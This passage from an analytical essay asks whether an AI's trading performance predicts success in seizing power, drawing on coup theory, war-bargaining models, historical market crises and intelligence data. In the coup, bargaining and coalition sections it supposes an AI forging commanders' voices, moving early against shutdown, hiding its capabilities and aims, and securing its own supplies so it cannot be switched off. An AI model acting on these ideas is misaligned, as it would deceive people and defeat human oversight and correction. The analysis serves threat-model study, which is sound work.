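Better reasoning can now help both by improving the estimates of these probabilities and by finding actions that nobody had considered. Suppose a party leader has a 40% chance of winning a vote in parliament, and could raise it to 55% by offering a small party control of the transport ministry. A leader who forecast perfectly but never thought of the offer would know the chance was 40% and would still probably lose.

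Steering is also harder to score than prediction. Good forecasters with the same information tend to make the same predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against. Two equally skilled generals may have opposite goals, so nobody can judge either without knowing what they want. Markets largely avoid this problem because nearly all traders want money. But in politics, a leader who loses an election and still forces the winner to repeal a hated law may have achieved the campaign's goal.

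In practice, prediction and steering overlap. A scientist who wants to predict how a material behaves has to plan experiments and find the right magnets. A hedge fund has to decide which data to buy, and it may split a large order to limit its effect on the price. Trading therefore tests some steering, but only within a narrow set of actions.

### Efficient prices and inefficient plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a related distinction in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the reference site Arbital. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a better strategy for its goals than the one it chooses. Whether an agent is efficient in either sense therefore depends on who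 it is compared with. The book gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. Most people could not find a better move than his, but the chess engine Stockfish could.

The short-term prices of heavily traded shares are epistemically efficient relative to almost everybody. Yudkowsky says asset markets have no equivalent of instrumental efficiency, because prices do not choose among strategies. Nobody knows how to set up a market for $100 million that would produce the best possible design for a nuclear power plant. Companies are not instrumentally efficient either. When a company fires its chief executive, its share price often jumps, even though many investors had known for years that keeping the person was a mistake. The mistake lasted because those investors could not make money by correcting it.

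A contender for power competes against governments, parties and armies, and there is no good reason to think their plans are as hard to improve on as market prices. This is a substantial reason not to infer too much from an AI's failure at trading.

However, the investors in Yudkowsky's example already knew the better strategy and couldn't act on it, because knowing how a ministry should be run doesn't give anyone the authority to run it. Better reasoning is more immediately useful against an opponent's mistakes, which can be exploited without the opponent's permission. A general who finds an unguarded bridge, for example, can cross it. An AI also wouldn't have to be efficient relative to all of humanity to win such a contest. One commenter on the Arbital article argues that, for superintelligence in general, efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects people worry about but necessary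 for almost none of them.

### Coups as coordination games

Military coups show how much can depend on changing other people's beliefs. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of coups fail. Singh thinks of a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. In a coordination game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as he is quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

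Suppose two garrison commanders must each decide whether to back a coup. Both prefer the present government, but would much rather be on the winning side than fight each other. In the table, the first number in each cell is what commander A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B backs the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
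| **A stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both stay loyal, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both back the coup, even though both would have preferred the government to survive. What A should do depends on $q$, the probability that B will back the coup. Backing it is worth $2q$ to A and staying loyal is worth $3(1-q)$, so A should join if

$$2q > 3(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.6$$

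A plotter who raises each commander's estimate of $q$ from 50% to 70% wins both garrisons without changing what either commander wants. Plotters have often tried to do this by seizing the main radio station and announcing that nearly the whole army has joined them. A review in Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact". A false announcement may become true within an hour.

Governments can also change the commanders' payoffs and expectations. Suppose that a commander who backs the coup alone now faces execution, which lowers that commander's payoff from 0 to −4, while the loyal commander still gets 0. Backing the coup is then worth $2q - 4(1-q)$, and the threshold rises from 60% to about 78%. A president who looks calm on television can also lower $q$ directly.

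Some of the evidence for Singh's theory is weaker than the rest. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages that reached senior officers and discouraged many of them from resisting, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that loyalty mattered more than messaging in this case. Singh also found that coups led by more senior officers succeed more often. Coordination would explain this, because officers expect others to follow a general, but so would the battle theory, because generals command more troops.

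Even if the theory explains only some coups, it shows how trading differs from plotting. A trader who bet on the coup would try to estimate $q$, whereas a plotter would mainly try to raise it. Imitating the voices of a dozen commanders at once might make this easier for an AI. But officers who expected such forgeries would wait for confirmation from someone they could see, and an AI has no rank of its own to make its success seem inevitable.

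### Force and bargaining

Contenders can also use force, or get concessions by threatening it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides that would both suffer losses in a war don't agree beforehand on a division that leaves both better off than fighting would.

In the model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability $p$, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A can therefore expect $p - c_A$ from fighting, and B can expect $1 - p - c_B$. If both care only about the average result, they will prefer to fighting any settlement that gives A a share $x$ such that

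$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each side damage worth 10% of the prize. A can expect 50% of the prize from fighting and B can expect 30%, so any settlement that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both. This range is 20 percentage points wide, which is the sum of the damage to the two sides.

Strategic skill can help A both in bargaining and in forming alliances. A skilled negotiator might get A 70% instead of 50% without enlarging its army. An alliance that raised A's chance of victory to 70% would shift the whole range up to 60–80%. How well AI systems do either in tests of negotiation and simulated crises is a separate question.

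Under these assumptions, there should always be a range of settlements that both sides would accept, so Fearon has to explain why wars happen. One explanation is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If B mistakenly believes that it has a 65% chance of winning, it will hold out for at least 55% of the prize. A wants at least 50%, so their demands add up to more than the whole prize. A could try to correct B's mistake by describing its strength, but a weak state would make the same claims, so B has no reason to believe them. To convince B, A might have to do something that a weak state would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its troops, and that can start a war.

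Fearon illustrates the problem with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge to get a better deal. The Russians would not have believed general statements about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it. A trader who knows more than the market can buy an underpriced asset without convincing the seller that it is underpriced.

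The other main explanation is that neither side can commit to a deal. Suppose the two states will divide the prize permanently next year, and that by then A's chance of victory will have risen from 60% to 90%. With the same costs, any settlement next year will give A between 80% and 100%, so B will get at most 20%. B can expect 30% from a war today. A would gladly promise to leave B 35% next year, but once A is stronger, nobody can make it keep the promise. B may therefore attack now, although a binding promise would leave both better off.

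Powell (2006) similarly finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. People who see an AI becoming much more powerful have a reason to act before it is too late, and an AI that expects people to shut it down or replace it has a similar reason to move early. An AI could avoid alarming people by hiding how capable it is, but it would then get none of the concessions that visible strength can win.

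*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions in Fearon's bargaining theory are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute leads to war depends partly on chance. The theory therefore doesn't make wars predictable, and clever and mediocre strategists alike can end up in wars they didn't want.

### Who controls the rules

Traders, unlike the states in Fearon's model, normally have an authority above them that can enforce an agreement. In a futures market, people agree today on the price of something to be delivered later. They put down a deposit, called margin, and must add cash whenever the price moves against them. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and makes sure each gets paid, so a trader doesn't have to know or trust the person on the other side.

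The exchange can also demand bigger deposits from traders, limit how many contracts anyone may hold, suspend trading or cancel trades. A regulator can punish the exchange, a court can overrule it, and a legislature can change the law that binds all of them. In ordinary trading, people can reasonably treat these rules as fixed.

In a struggle for power, rivals often fight for control of institutions such as courts and election commissions. A president who appoints the judges and the election commission can influence who may stand in the next election and who is declared the winner. Courts and commissions can also stop a president, but only if the people who control the armed forces and public money obey them.

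The contrast is less sharp for very large traders, because coalitions or rule changes have decided some of the biggest contests in financial history.

### Silver in 1980

In 1979, the Texan oil heirs Bunker and Herbert Hunt and companies connected with them bought large amounts of silver. *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, puts their position at more than 195 million ounces by the end of the year, about 15% of the estimated world stock. Roughly half of it was in futures contracts, which let a buyer control more than $170,000 of silver with a deposit of $30,000. The price rose from under $10 an ounce in July to $34.45 at the end of December, and passed $50 on 17 January 1980.

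The exchanges had already begun to change the rules by raising margins and limiting the size of traders' positions. On 21 January, Comex, the main New York metals exchange, barred futures traders from opening new positions except for genuine hedging. The Chicago Board of Trade imposed a similar restriction on contracts for the next few months. The next day, the price fell by about $10, to $34. On 4 February, Comex doubled the margin on positions as large as the Hunts', from $30,000 to $60,000 a contract at some firms.

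The Hunts borrowed heavily to keep going, but the price began falling again in March and reached $10.80 on 27 March. At that price, the silver they had held at the start of the year would have been worth about $2.1 billion, down from $6.7 billion. They had stopped paying their brokers a day or two earlier, when they owed around $1.75 billion. A group of 13 banks eventually lent the family's oil company $1.1 billion to pay off the silver debts.

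Herbert Hunt blamed the exchanges, writing in The New American's *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle* that the new rules had made him "a seller without buyers". The timing partly supports him, but the SEC staff also note that high prices had reduced industrial demand and tempted other owners to sell silver. The exchanges also eased their rules at least once. On 26 March, Comex cut margins by a third after Bache, a broker with large Hunt accounts, asked for relief.

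A civil jury later found that three Hunt brothers had plotted to corner the silver market (Deseret News, *3 Hunt guilty in plot to corner silver market*). Bunker Hunt settled with the federal futures regulator, accepting a $10 million penalty and a ban from all commodity trading (Los Angeles Times, *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt*, 1989).

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose partners included leading finance theorists. It returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. Its most important bets were that unusually large gaps between the prices of similar assets would narrow. The fund began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), an official American inquiry by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets.

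On 17 August, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere rushed into safer assets, and the gaps widened. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August and had $2.3 billion of capital left to support more than $125 billion of assets. Its trading partners demanded as much collateral as they could get. By 21 September, the fund was so short of cash that it might have defaulted within two days.

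On 22 September, four of the firms with the most to lose began working on an alternative. The next morning, a separate group of investors offered to buy the portfolio, but the offer fell through. That evening, 14 firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund and control of its operations. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided the meeting rooms and urged the firms to find the least disruptive solution that served their collective interest.

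The firms faced a coordination problem as well as a financial one. Each had a reason to seize whatever collateral it could, but if all had done so, the fund would have collapsed and they would have had to sell its assets into a falling market. The rescue cost them less than they expected to lose from a default. In Fearon's terms, the losses from a fight left room for a settlement. LTCM's partners had little bargaining power by then because they no longer had the cash to wait, even if their bets would eventually have paid off.

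### Nickel in 2022

In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled a whole morning's nickel trades. Many traders had sold nickel short, and when the price rose, they tried to buy nickel to close their positions, which helped push the price higher. The table shows the price of nickel for delivery in three months, taken from the *Final Notice* (2025) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the exchange.

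| London time | Price per tonne | What the exchange did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 1.00am | Just under $30,000 | Opened as usual |
| 7 March, 6.59pm | $50,300 | Closed for the night, after managers had discussed suspending trading and decided to wait |
| 8 March, 4.49am | $60,000 | Junior staff in Hong Kong switched off the automatic price limits |
| 8 March, 6.08am | $101,365 | Senior managers had just begun discussing the price |
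| 8 March, 6.33am | $80,010 | Trading continued |
| 8 March, 8.15am | No trading | Suspended the market, and later cancelled every trade made since midnight |

At a nickel price of $80,000, the clearing house would have had to demand about $20 billion in margin from the exchange's members, and several would probably have defaulted. Insurance Journal's *UK Watchdog Fines London Metal Exchange Over Handling of 2022 Nickel Crisis* (2025) puts the value of the cancelled trades at $12 billion. Someone who sold at $100,000 and bought back at $80,000 half an hour later would have forecast the fall accurately but earned nothing, because the trades were cancelled.

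The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street challenged the cancellation, but the High Court ruled it lawful, according to *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*, a note by the London law firm Macfarlanes. The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million for weak controls on extreme price movements, not for cancelling the trades.

### Openings for a planner and for its opponents

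These events were exceptional and have little bearing on a language model trading $100,000 of shares. But they show that the wider set of actions available in power struggles doesn't automatically favour the cleverest player. The Hunts and LTCM had both made a great deal of money, at least on paper, before other people restricted what they could do or took control away from them.

A larger choice of actions helps a capable planner find opportunities. With ten factions to approach, there are 1,023 possible sets of allies, before deciding what to offer each one. Most would be useless, but people could not examine them all carefully, and a machine might find a good one that everyone else had overlooked. A small trader choosing how many shares to buy has nothing comparable to discover. To this extent, we can infer little about an AI's chances in politics from a trading failure.

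A majority that feels threatened has the same range of actions available. It can form a coalition (as LTCM's creditors did), exclude the offender (as the regulator excluded Bunker Hunt), or change the rules. Traders seldom have to worry about this, because a fund that keeps winning under the rules can normally keep its winnings. A contender for power who is visibly winning, however, gives everyone else a reason to unite. An AI could therefore be an excellent trader and still do badly once its opponents were free to unite against it.

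A coalition against an AI might break up. If two human factions control a majority in an assembly and agree to split 100 government posts equally, an excluded AI could offer one of them 60 posts and keep 40 for itself or its supporters. But Fearon's commitment problem makes this harder for an AI that wants lasting control. Once it had won, nobody could make it honour the deal, so a faction that understood this would have little reason to accept. Human plotters have the same difficulty and still find partners, partly because each partner hopes to prevail later. An AI could also hide its aims, or be so useful day to day that its allies didn't think far ahead.

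The majority must also notice the danger in time. In all three market cases, the people who eventually had to act could not see how big the problem was. The Hunts' brokers did not know how much silver the family held through other firms, LTCM's trading partners saw little beyond their own dealings with the fund, and the LME could not see the large private contracts that were driving the price of nickel. An AI that spread its activities across many companies and countries could hide their scale in the same way, which would give it more time to build on an early lead.

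Late action still worked in these cases because the players depended on the people acting against them. The Hunts needed an exchange to trade on and brokers to lend to them, and LTCM needed its creditors to keep accepting its collateral. An AI that runs in other people's data centres and needs their money and electricity would be vulnerable in the same way, however good its plans were. A coalition formed at the last minute would have much less to threaten it with if the AI had secured its own supplies, or if its opponents could not shut it off without shutting down their own hospitals and banks.

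## What a small advantage is worth

An AI might be only slightly better than its opponents at forecasting or planning. How much it would gain from this depends on how skill affects results, which differs greatly between markets and struggles for power.

### How large orders move prices

Traders limit their price impact by splitting a big order into many small ones. Each small order still moves the price slightly, and according to *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011), these movements soon account for most of the total cost as the overall order gets larger.

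The movement follows a surprisingly regular pattern. Suppose a trader buys $Q$ shares of a company on a day when $V$ shares change hands, and the price typically moves by a fraction $\sigma$ in a day. The order then pushes the price up by about

$$I = c\,\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$$

where $c$ is a constant not far from 1. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only twice as far. Take a share that typically moves 2% a day, with $c$ at 0.84, the average in Tokyo. Buying 1% of the day's volume would raise the price by 0.17%, and buying 4% would raise it by 0.34%.

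Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this square-root rule on eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that link every order to a trading account. Across all heavily traded shares, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a bias in their method. It was also close to a half when they studied 1,293 active traders individually, so the rule does not seem to depend on a trader's strategy. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same exponent for Apple shares.

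*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the rule holds only approximately, for orders that are a small part of trading volume and are filled neither very quickly nor very slowly. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, argues that it applies to trades that carry little information about where the price is heading. For well-informed trades, he expects impact to grow more nearly in proportion to order size.

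### What a better forecast earns

Suppose a trader has good reason to expect a share to end up $e$ dollars above today's price. If price impact adds $k\sqrt{Q}$ to the average price paid for $Q$ shares, the expected profit is

$$\pi(Q) = eQ - kQ^{1.5}$$

The trader should keep buying until one more share would add nothing to the profit:

$$\frac{d\pi}{dQ} = e - 1.5\,k\sqrt{Q} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad Q = \frac{4e^2}{9k^2}$$

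Putting this quantity back into the first equation gives the largest possible profit:

$$\pi_{\max} = \frac{4e^3}{9k^2} - \frac{8e^3}{27k^2} = \frac{4e^3}{27k^2}$$

The table shows what happens if $k$ is a tenth of a cent, with profits rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Shares bought | Profit if the edge is $1 a share | Profit if the edge is $2 a share |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $68,000 | $168,000 |
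| 200,000 | $111,000 | $311,000 |
| 400,000 | $147,000 | $547,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Most profitable number | $148,000 (444,000 shares) | $1,185,000 (1,778,000 shares) |

Extra capital has sharply diminishing returns here. With an edge of $1 a share, going from 200,000 shares to 400,000 adds only $36,000 in profit, and a trader who buys a million shares just breaks even. But doubling the edge multiplies the best possible profit by eight, because the trader can buy four times as many shares and earn twice as much on each. A 10% better edge raises the best possible profit by 33%.

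If impact grows as $Q^\delta$, the maximum profit is proportional to $e^{1+1/\delta}$, so profit rises faster than the edge $e$, and more steeply when $\delta$ is smaller. *Anomalous price impact* cites an estimate of 0.7 for London, at which doubling the edge would multiply profit by about 5.4. If Bonart is right that impact is close to proportional for very well-informed traders, doubling their edge would multiply profit by about four.

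If a trader's forecasts have a correlation $\rho$ with the actual pricing errors, the typical edge is proportional to $\rho$, and under the square-root rule the maximum profit is proportional to $\rho^3$. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the maximum profit by eight. At a correlation of 1, the trader already knows every pricing error, so better reasoning about prices can't increase profit further.

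Returns in markets therefore diminish with more capital, as the falling percentage returns of growing funds also show, but they don't necessarily diminish with more skill. For example, we can infer from Medallion's limited size how much capital its ideas can absorb, but not how much more the fund would earn if its forecasts were better.

### How decisive is superiority?

Economists describe struggles for power with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock used one to study interest groups lobbying for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied the idea more widely, to wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits. If the two sides have strengths $x$ and $y$, the first wins with probability

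$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

The exponent $m$ measures how decisive superiority is. The outcome is nearly random when $m$ is close to zero, but the stronger side almost always wins when $m$ is very large, even if its lead is small.

| Value of $m$ | Chance of winning if 10% stronger | If 50% stronger | If twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 62% | 88% | 97% |
| 10 | 72% | 98% | 99.9% |

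Strength in this formula combines skill with resources. If an AI uses every soldier, dollar or computer twice as effectively as its opponents but has only a tenth as many, its strength is a fifth of theirs. Its chance of winning is then 17% if $m$ is 1 and 0.03% if $m$ is 5. A decisive contest favours the side that is stronger overall, which may not be the more intelligent one.

It is also unclear what "10% stronger" would mean for reasoning. Researchers can count soldiers, but strategic skill has no agreed unit, and the value of $m$ depends on the unit. If they measured an army by the square of its headcount, their estimate of $m$ would halve without changing who won.

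Hirshleifer proposed an alternative formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths. In the formula above, 110 soldiers against 100 have the same chance as 1,100 against 1,000. In Hirshleifer's, the 1,100 have a much better chance than the 110 because they lead by 100 soldiers instead of 10. A side that commits nothing also keeps some chance of success, which Hirshleifer thought more realistic when the loser has refuges, information is poor or the winner gets tired.

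### Estimates from past battles

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated $m$ from historical battles. The estimate was 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, with strength measured by the number of soldiers, and 3.42 for 188 engagements in the Second World War. A 10% advantage would win about 52% of the time if $m$ is 0.70 and 58% if it is 3.42.

The Second World War data record a ratio of estimated combat power, which is meant to capture more than headcount. A poor measure of strength lowers the estimate of $m$, because some armies that seem weaker on paper are really stronger. The higher estimate for the Second World War therefore does not show that war became five times as decisive.

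The same problem affects comparisons between whole countries. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the standard measure of relative military power predicted the outcomes of military disputes barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it did far better, so strength evidently mattered more than the standard measure indicated. Henderson and Bayer also found in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* that states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win their wars.

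*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) summarises more direct evidence about skill, from a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600. Superior leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, superior morale by 27 and better intelligence about the enemy by 26. Superior technology had no clear effect. Good leadership is close to what people mean by strategic competence, but historians rated the armies' leadership and morale after they knew who had won, so they may have given the winners too much credit. Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias is not severe.

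Jia and Skaperdas describe a further difficulty with estimating $m$. Commanders change what they commit as a battle goes on, and a side that is clearly losing may withdraw its troops. The final numbers then partly reflect the result that researchers are trying to explain. Jia and Skaperdas found very little empirical work of this kind, even for ordinary warfare.

### When gains compound

A small advantage can become a large one if the contest has many rounds. Suppose the stronger side has the same advantage in every round, and whoever first gets $n$ wins ahead takes control. Its chance of taking control is

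$$\frac{x^{mn}}{x^{mn} + y^{mn}}$$

so the whole struggle behaves like a single contest with an exponent of $mn$. A side that is 10% stronger wins only 52% of individual rounds when $m$ is 1, but it has a 72% chance of getting ten wins ahead first. Traders with a small edge rely on repetition in a similar way, although each of their trades can be tiny. Someone who must stake everything on one coup can't.

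In a war, each success can also weaken the enemy's ability to reply. The engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled this during the First World War with the equations

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ay, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -ax$$

Each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, so $x^2 - y^2$ stays constant throughout the battle, where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of equally good soldiers on each side. If 110 soldiers fight 100 to the end, the larger army wins with $\sqrt{110^2 - 100^2}$, or about 46, still standing, and its lead grows from 10 soldiers to 46. Hwang explains that this version assumes soldiers can concentrate their fire. If they are shooting at hidden guerrillas, another version applies, and the larger army finishes with only 10.

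A winner may also capture money, weapons or territory, and people who want to be on the winning side may join it. But this compounding does not necessarily favour the more skilled side, because most of the benefit can go to whoever was lucky early on. Suppose one side is 10% stronger, $m$ is 1, and whoever wins the first round doubles its strength for a second and final round. The first-round winner wins the final round 67% of the time, but the side that started out stronger wins it only 53% of the time, barely more than the 52% in a single round.

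Markets have weaker versions of these effects. A successful fund can reinvest its profits, but price impact limits what the extra money earns. And driving a rival out of business doesn't stop other firms from entering.

### When other people push back

Political scientists say that states "balance" when they unite against a rising power and "bandwagon" when they join it. Schweller explains in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that conquest isn't worthwhile if neighbours unite against it each time, but that one victory can lead to many more if they are drawn to growing power.

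Suppose one contender has a strength of 110 and two others have 100 each. If $m$ is 10 and each fights alone, the leader has a 56% chance of winning. If the other two combine their strength, the leader's chance falls to 0.3%. When $m$ is 1, the leader has a 35% chance whether or not the others combine. The more decisive superior strength is, the more a slightly stronger contender has to fear from a coalition.

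Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied alliances over the last five centuries and found that European states frequently united against a power that threatened to dominate the continent. They were much less likely to unite against the leading sea power, and when power at sea became more concentrated, states formed more alliances with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. By analogy, people might tolerate or even support a powerful AI for a long time if it mostly sold them useful services.

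Coalitions can also exclude the strongest group within a country. Hwang modelled bargaining among capitalists, workers, landlords and peasants, and found that when economic conflict between them intensified, the other classes might shut out the most powerful one, leaving it worse off despite its early lead. Weak contenders can also catch up by putting a larger share of their resources into the fight. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argues that poorer sides have good reason to do this and often gain on richer ones as a result. The richer side pulls further ahead only if the conflict is decisive enough.

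A conqueror can also take on too much. Napoleon's victories gave him soldiers from much of Europe, and Prussia and Austria sent troops to support his invasion of Russia in 1812. A rebellion in Spain was already tying down a large French army. After the Russian campaign failed, Prussia and Austria changed sides, and in 1814 the coalition took Paris. Napoleon's gains had compounded for years, but many of his supporters backed him only while he seemed likely to win.

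People who start wars often misjudge their chances. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945.

### Why trading results cannot reveal $m$

A trading record depends on the trader's edge, the cost of moving prices and luck, so it can't be used to estimate $m$. Suppose we somehow learned from an AI's profits that it was exactly 10% better than its rivals, and suppose the same lead would carry over to a struggle for power in which both sides had equal resources. With the same trading record, its chance of winning would be 52% if $m$ were 1 and 72% if $m$ were 10.

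Trading results could therefore overstate or understate an AI's advantage in a power struggle. If such struggles depend heavily on luck, an AI that makes a fortune by repeating a tiny edge thousands of times may have little advantage in a single coup. If they are decisive, or if early gains compound without provoking others to unite against the AI, a lead too small to see clearly in trading results could be enough to win.

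Past battles are not conclusive evidence about AI, because humans fought and commanded on both sides. In none of them could one side reason far better than any person or run thousands of copies of its best strategist. The value of $m$ may also differ between a cyberattack and an election, for example, and both sides would try to influence which kind of contest took place. An AI with a small lead would want a contest in which small leads are decisive, while its opponents could try to make the outcome depend on things the AI could not control.

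## Evidence from politics, negotiation and simulated crises

Records of past battles usually show which army was larger, but rarely which commander was more intelligent. Better data on intelligence come from Finland and Sweden, which tested nearly every young man before his military service. Economists have since matched the scores with the men's share trades, jobs and political careers, so we can compare how much intelligence helps in markets and in leadership.

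### Test scores and trading profits

In *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011) combined men's scores on the Finnish army's test of mathematics, language and logic with the official register of share ownership, which lists every trade that Finnish households made in Helsinki-listed shares from January 1995 to November 2002. The test has 120 questions, and most men take it at 19 or 20, before they have traded much. Scores run from 1 to 9, where 5 is roughly average, one point is half a standard deviation and about 4% of men score 9.

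Investors who scored 9 earned an average of 14.8% a year, 2.2 percentage points more than those who scored 4 or less. That gap alone is weak evidence (p = 0.076), but it grew to 4.9 points (p = 0.01) when the researchers gave more weight to the days on which more members of each group owned shares. The extra 2.7 points came from timing. Above-average scorers were buying into technology companies until the second half of 1999, shortly before prices peaked, whereas below-average scorers made up most of the newcomers in 2000 and 2001.

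The two groups' portfolios were about equally sensitive to the market and to common investment styles, so extra risk doesn't explain the gap. High scorers were less prone to some common mistakes. Many investors hate to sell at a loss, even when the loss would reduce their tax bill. Suppose an investor has to sell one of two shares and would normally be equally likely to choose either. If one has lost more than 30% of its value, the chance of selling it falls to 29% for a man with the top score and to 20% for a man with the lowest. High scorers also copied other private investors' purchases less. In *IQ, trading behavior, and performance*, the published version of the study, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2012) also credit high scorers with better stock picking and trade execution.

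A related study by the same economists, CFA Institute's *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2012), found a smaller difference. In its estimate, men with the lowest score would earn at least 0.21 to 0.33 points a year less than men with the highest if both groups took the same fairly high risk. This estimate seems to be based on the kinds of portfolio each group held, which would leave out most of the effect of good timing.

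The 2.2-point gap is between two groups of amateurs. It is evidence that intelligence helps people earn more in markets, at least when some of the other traders are careless, but it doesn't show that the high scorers could have beaten a hedge fund, or even an index fund.

### The scores of politicians and chief executives

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence matters less in leadership than in expert work, citing Swedish army scores on a scale from 1 to 9. The scores come from research by Ernesto Dal Bó and co-authors on Swedish politicians.

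| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average score | Standard deviations above the average man | Average yearly earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
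| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The leaders earn more than the experts but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman expect AI's main advantage over people to be processing a lot of information quickly, and they regard the ability measured by tests like this one as the nearest human equivalent. If that ability were the key to leading a company or a country, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the average. The leaders' scores average less than one standard deviation above it. The test gives everyone in the top 4% the same score, 9, so it can't identify the top 0.1%, but this limit doesn't explain the low averages, because none of them is close to 9.

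A larger study of chief executives, *Are CEOs born leaders?* by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, found broadly similar results. It covered 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company, with assets of at least 10 billion kronor ($1.3 billion), scored higher than 83% of men. Only 17% of these executives were in the top 4%.

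Companies had many cleverer candidates to choose from. Judging from the figures, the sample included roughly 145 chief executives of large companies and about 1,300 men in the top 0.1% for intelligence, or about nine such men for each job.

However, people who trade shares don't score especially high either. The Finnish investors averaged 5.75, just under half a standard deviation above the 4.83 average for all Finnish men. Heads of small Swedish companies were about as far above average. Swedish finance professionals earned more than doctors, lawyers or engineers, yet as a group they scored no higher than the heads of large companies. If modest scores mean that intelligence matters little in leadership, they should mean the same for finance. The Swedish figures so give little reason to think that intelligence matters much more in one field than in the other.

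### Why leaders can have modest scores even if intelligence helps

Boards and voters look for several qualities at once. Adams and colleagues estimated how much three traits contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability accounted for 58% of the combined weight, intelligence for 31% and height for 12%. Army psychologists had judged noncognitive ability in an interview, looking for persistence, emotional stability and a willingness to take responsibility. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points. On the three traits combined, the median large-company chief executive ranked above 95% of men.

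A simple model shows what this kind of selection does to average scores. Let $S$ be a person's overall suitability for leadership and $C$ their intelligence, both measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed, with a correlation of $\rho$. People whose suitability is $s$ then have an average intelligence of

$$E[C \mid S = s] = \rho s$$

If the heads of large companies are three standard deviations above average in suitability, their average intelligence of 0.85 standard deviations above the mean implies that $\rho$ is about 0.28. Leaders can therefore be exceptionally suitable but only moderately intelligent, even though greater intelligence would make each of them more suitable.

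In this model, each extra standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.28 to suitability. Someone average in every other way would need to be almost 11 standard deviations above average in intelligence to match the leaders, which is far beyond any human. People who expect high returns to intelligence think a machine could reach that level, while sceptics can reply that the benefits would level off long before then. The Swedish data can't settle this because they cover only the narrow range of human ability.

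Within that range, though, the benefits of intelligence don't appear to level off. To check whether very high intelligence might handicap an executive, Adams and colleagues split the highest scorers into groups of about 1% of the population and compared their pay. Except at the very lowest scores, each step up in intelligence went with a roughly constant percentage increase in pay. The effect was small, since all three traits together explained only about 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay.

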